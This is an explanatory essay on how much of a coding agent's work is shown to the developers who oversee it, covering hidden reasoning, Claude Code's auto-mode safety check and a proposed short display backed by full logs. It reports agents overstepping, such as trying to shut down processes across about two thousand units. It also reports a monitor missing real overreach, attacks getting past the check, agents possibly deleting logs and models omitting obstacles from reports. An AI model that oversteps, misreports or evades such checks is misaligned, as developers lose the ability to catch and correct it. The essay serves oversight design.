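| New models can leave obstacles out of their reports more often | OpenAI | Measured in two tests |

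Supporters of showing less have better data, partly because Anthropic can measure approvals and blocked commands across its whole user base. Critics would need an experiment in which developers use the same agent with and without file names, and researchers count how many of the agent's mistakes the developers catch. Until someone runs that experiment, the critics' lack of data is weak evidence that file names don't matter.

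### Four points on which the answer depends

A developer can still get file names from verbose mode or the saved session, but reasoning is much harder to recover. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, users never see the raw reasoning, only a summary written by a different model, and newer models leave out even the summary unless someone asks for it. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his saved sessions to read the reasoning and finding only a 600-character encrypted signature, for which Anthropic holds the key. A developer who wants the summaries therefore has to turn them on before the session in which something goes wrong.

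**Who chooses what to hide.** Cherny replied to critics that they could change the settings. That helps those who know the settings exist, but many users keep the default even when they can change it. When Anthropic lowered the default effort level, it told users and made the control easier to find, but most kept the default. Some later changes gave users less control. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) removed the permission prompt for tool use by "mods", add-ons that the agent can write for Claude Code, even where the user's own rules require a prompt. Rules that forbid an action outright still apply. The EU AI Act wouldn't settle what users must be shown, even where it covers such a system, because it doesn't list the signals an overseer needs.

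Showing an overseer fewer signals may weaken control if it keeps them from acting in time. If a coding agent reads the wrong file, a developer can interrupt it before it does much harm. Edits within a project are also fairly safe to review later, because version-control software keeps the earlier copies. But later review comes too late if the agent deletes shared data or publishes a secret. In one incident inside Anthropic, the agent tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand computing units, and auto mode blocked the command before it ran. No one watching a scrolling display could have reacted quickly enough. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in when necessary, but he goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams. That seems about right, since intervening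 late does much more harm there.

Anthropic designed auto mode using its own record of past incidents, and the default rules cover more than twenty kinds of action. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, then found attacks that got through. The check's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. This is a sensible way to deal with known dangers, but it can't show how many unknown ones remain.

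The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning is an example of a fault nobody had listed. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It was harder to find because another change, to how the program displayed reasoning, happened to suppress it in most command-line sessions. Users still noticed that the agent was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. A display limited to dangerous commands would have shown none of these symptoms. The expected value of revealed information (EVRI) similarly does not account for faults outside its model.

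Wu's standard for removing human review has the same problem. Her team stops reviewing changes to certain files once the AI reviewer catches 100% of the issues there, but the team can only count issues that somebody has found. It adds the changes behind each incident to its tests, so the AI reviewer should improve, but only after the incident has done damage.

### A short display with full records behind it

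A middle position would combine a short default view, a few signals that don't depend on the agent's account, and a complete record. Nobody in the Claude Code dispute proposes all three, but parts of it have supporters. Cherny wants the short view, with more detail on request. Sawers reports that the developer of claude-devtools wanted "full observability without the noise". That free program rebuilds file reads, edits and searches from Claude Code's saved sessions. Anthropic supports independent checks, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The American nuclear approach is similar, with a concise safety display that supplements the full set of instruments.

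For a coding agent, it might look like this:

| Signal | Where it comes from | How the developer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the files read and changed | The program that carries out the agent's actions | Always, shortened if there are many |
| Tests expected, run, skipped and failed | The testing software | Always |
| Actions the automatic check blocked or couldn't judge | The check | Alert |
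| Irreversible actions, or ones that affect other people | The program that carries out the agent's actions | A request for approval before the action |
| The agent's plan and final report | The agent | Always, labeled as its own account |
| Full commands, outputs and edits | The saved session | On request |

Claude Code has moved partly in this direction. Since April 2026 it has notified users when auto mode blocks a command. On October 30 Anthropic stopped letting users approve a blocked action from the list of recent blocks if they can't read it in full, for instance because the terminal window is too short. On November 3 it added a notice for when the check gives no answer about an action by a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts. Before that, the main view showed nothing in such cases.

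The complete record needs protection too. An agent that can run commands on a developer's computer may be able to edit or delete a log stored there, so at least one copy should be kept somewhere the agent can't write. Auto mode's rules already treat turning off logging as an action to block. People can also lose records by accident. Until April 2026, setting Claude Code to keep sessions for zero days stopped it from saving them, without warning.

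Cherny's critics could object that users will stop looking at anything but the short view, and experience with default settings suggests that most users would. A full record that users never open is mainly useful to investigators, as the magnetic tape at Three Mile Island was. A team could reduce this problem by having someone read a random sample of complete sessions each week. This would also help people keep up their knowledge of how the agent works, but it would take some of the time that companies bought the agent to save.

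A supporter of Wu's approach could object that if people stop only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, asking them to approve even the most serious ones may add delay and a false sense of safety. The best reply is that a developer who gets two requests a day, each with a plain explanation of what could go wrong, would probably review them more carefully than a tester on the fiftieth request. That is plausible, but Anthropic's study didn't test it.

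Signals that look independent may also share weaknesses. The automatic check is a Claude model, so it could have some of the same weaknesses as the agent. In March it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A count from the testing software avoids that error, but it can't show whether the user agreed.

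When designers shorten the overseer's display, it is also safer to let the agent keep writing what it needs for the work. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude to use no more than 25 words between actions and about 100 in its final answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company withdrew the instruction.
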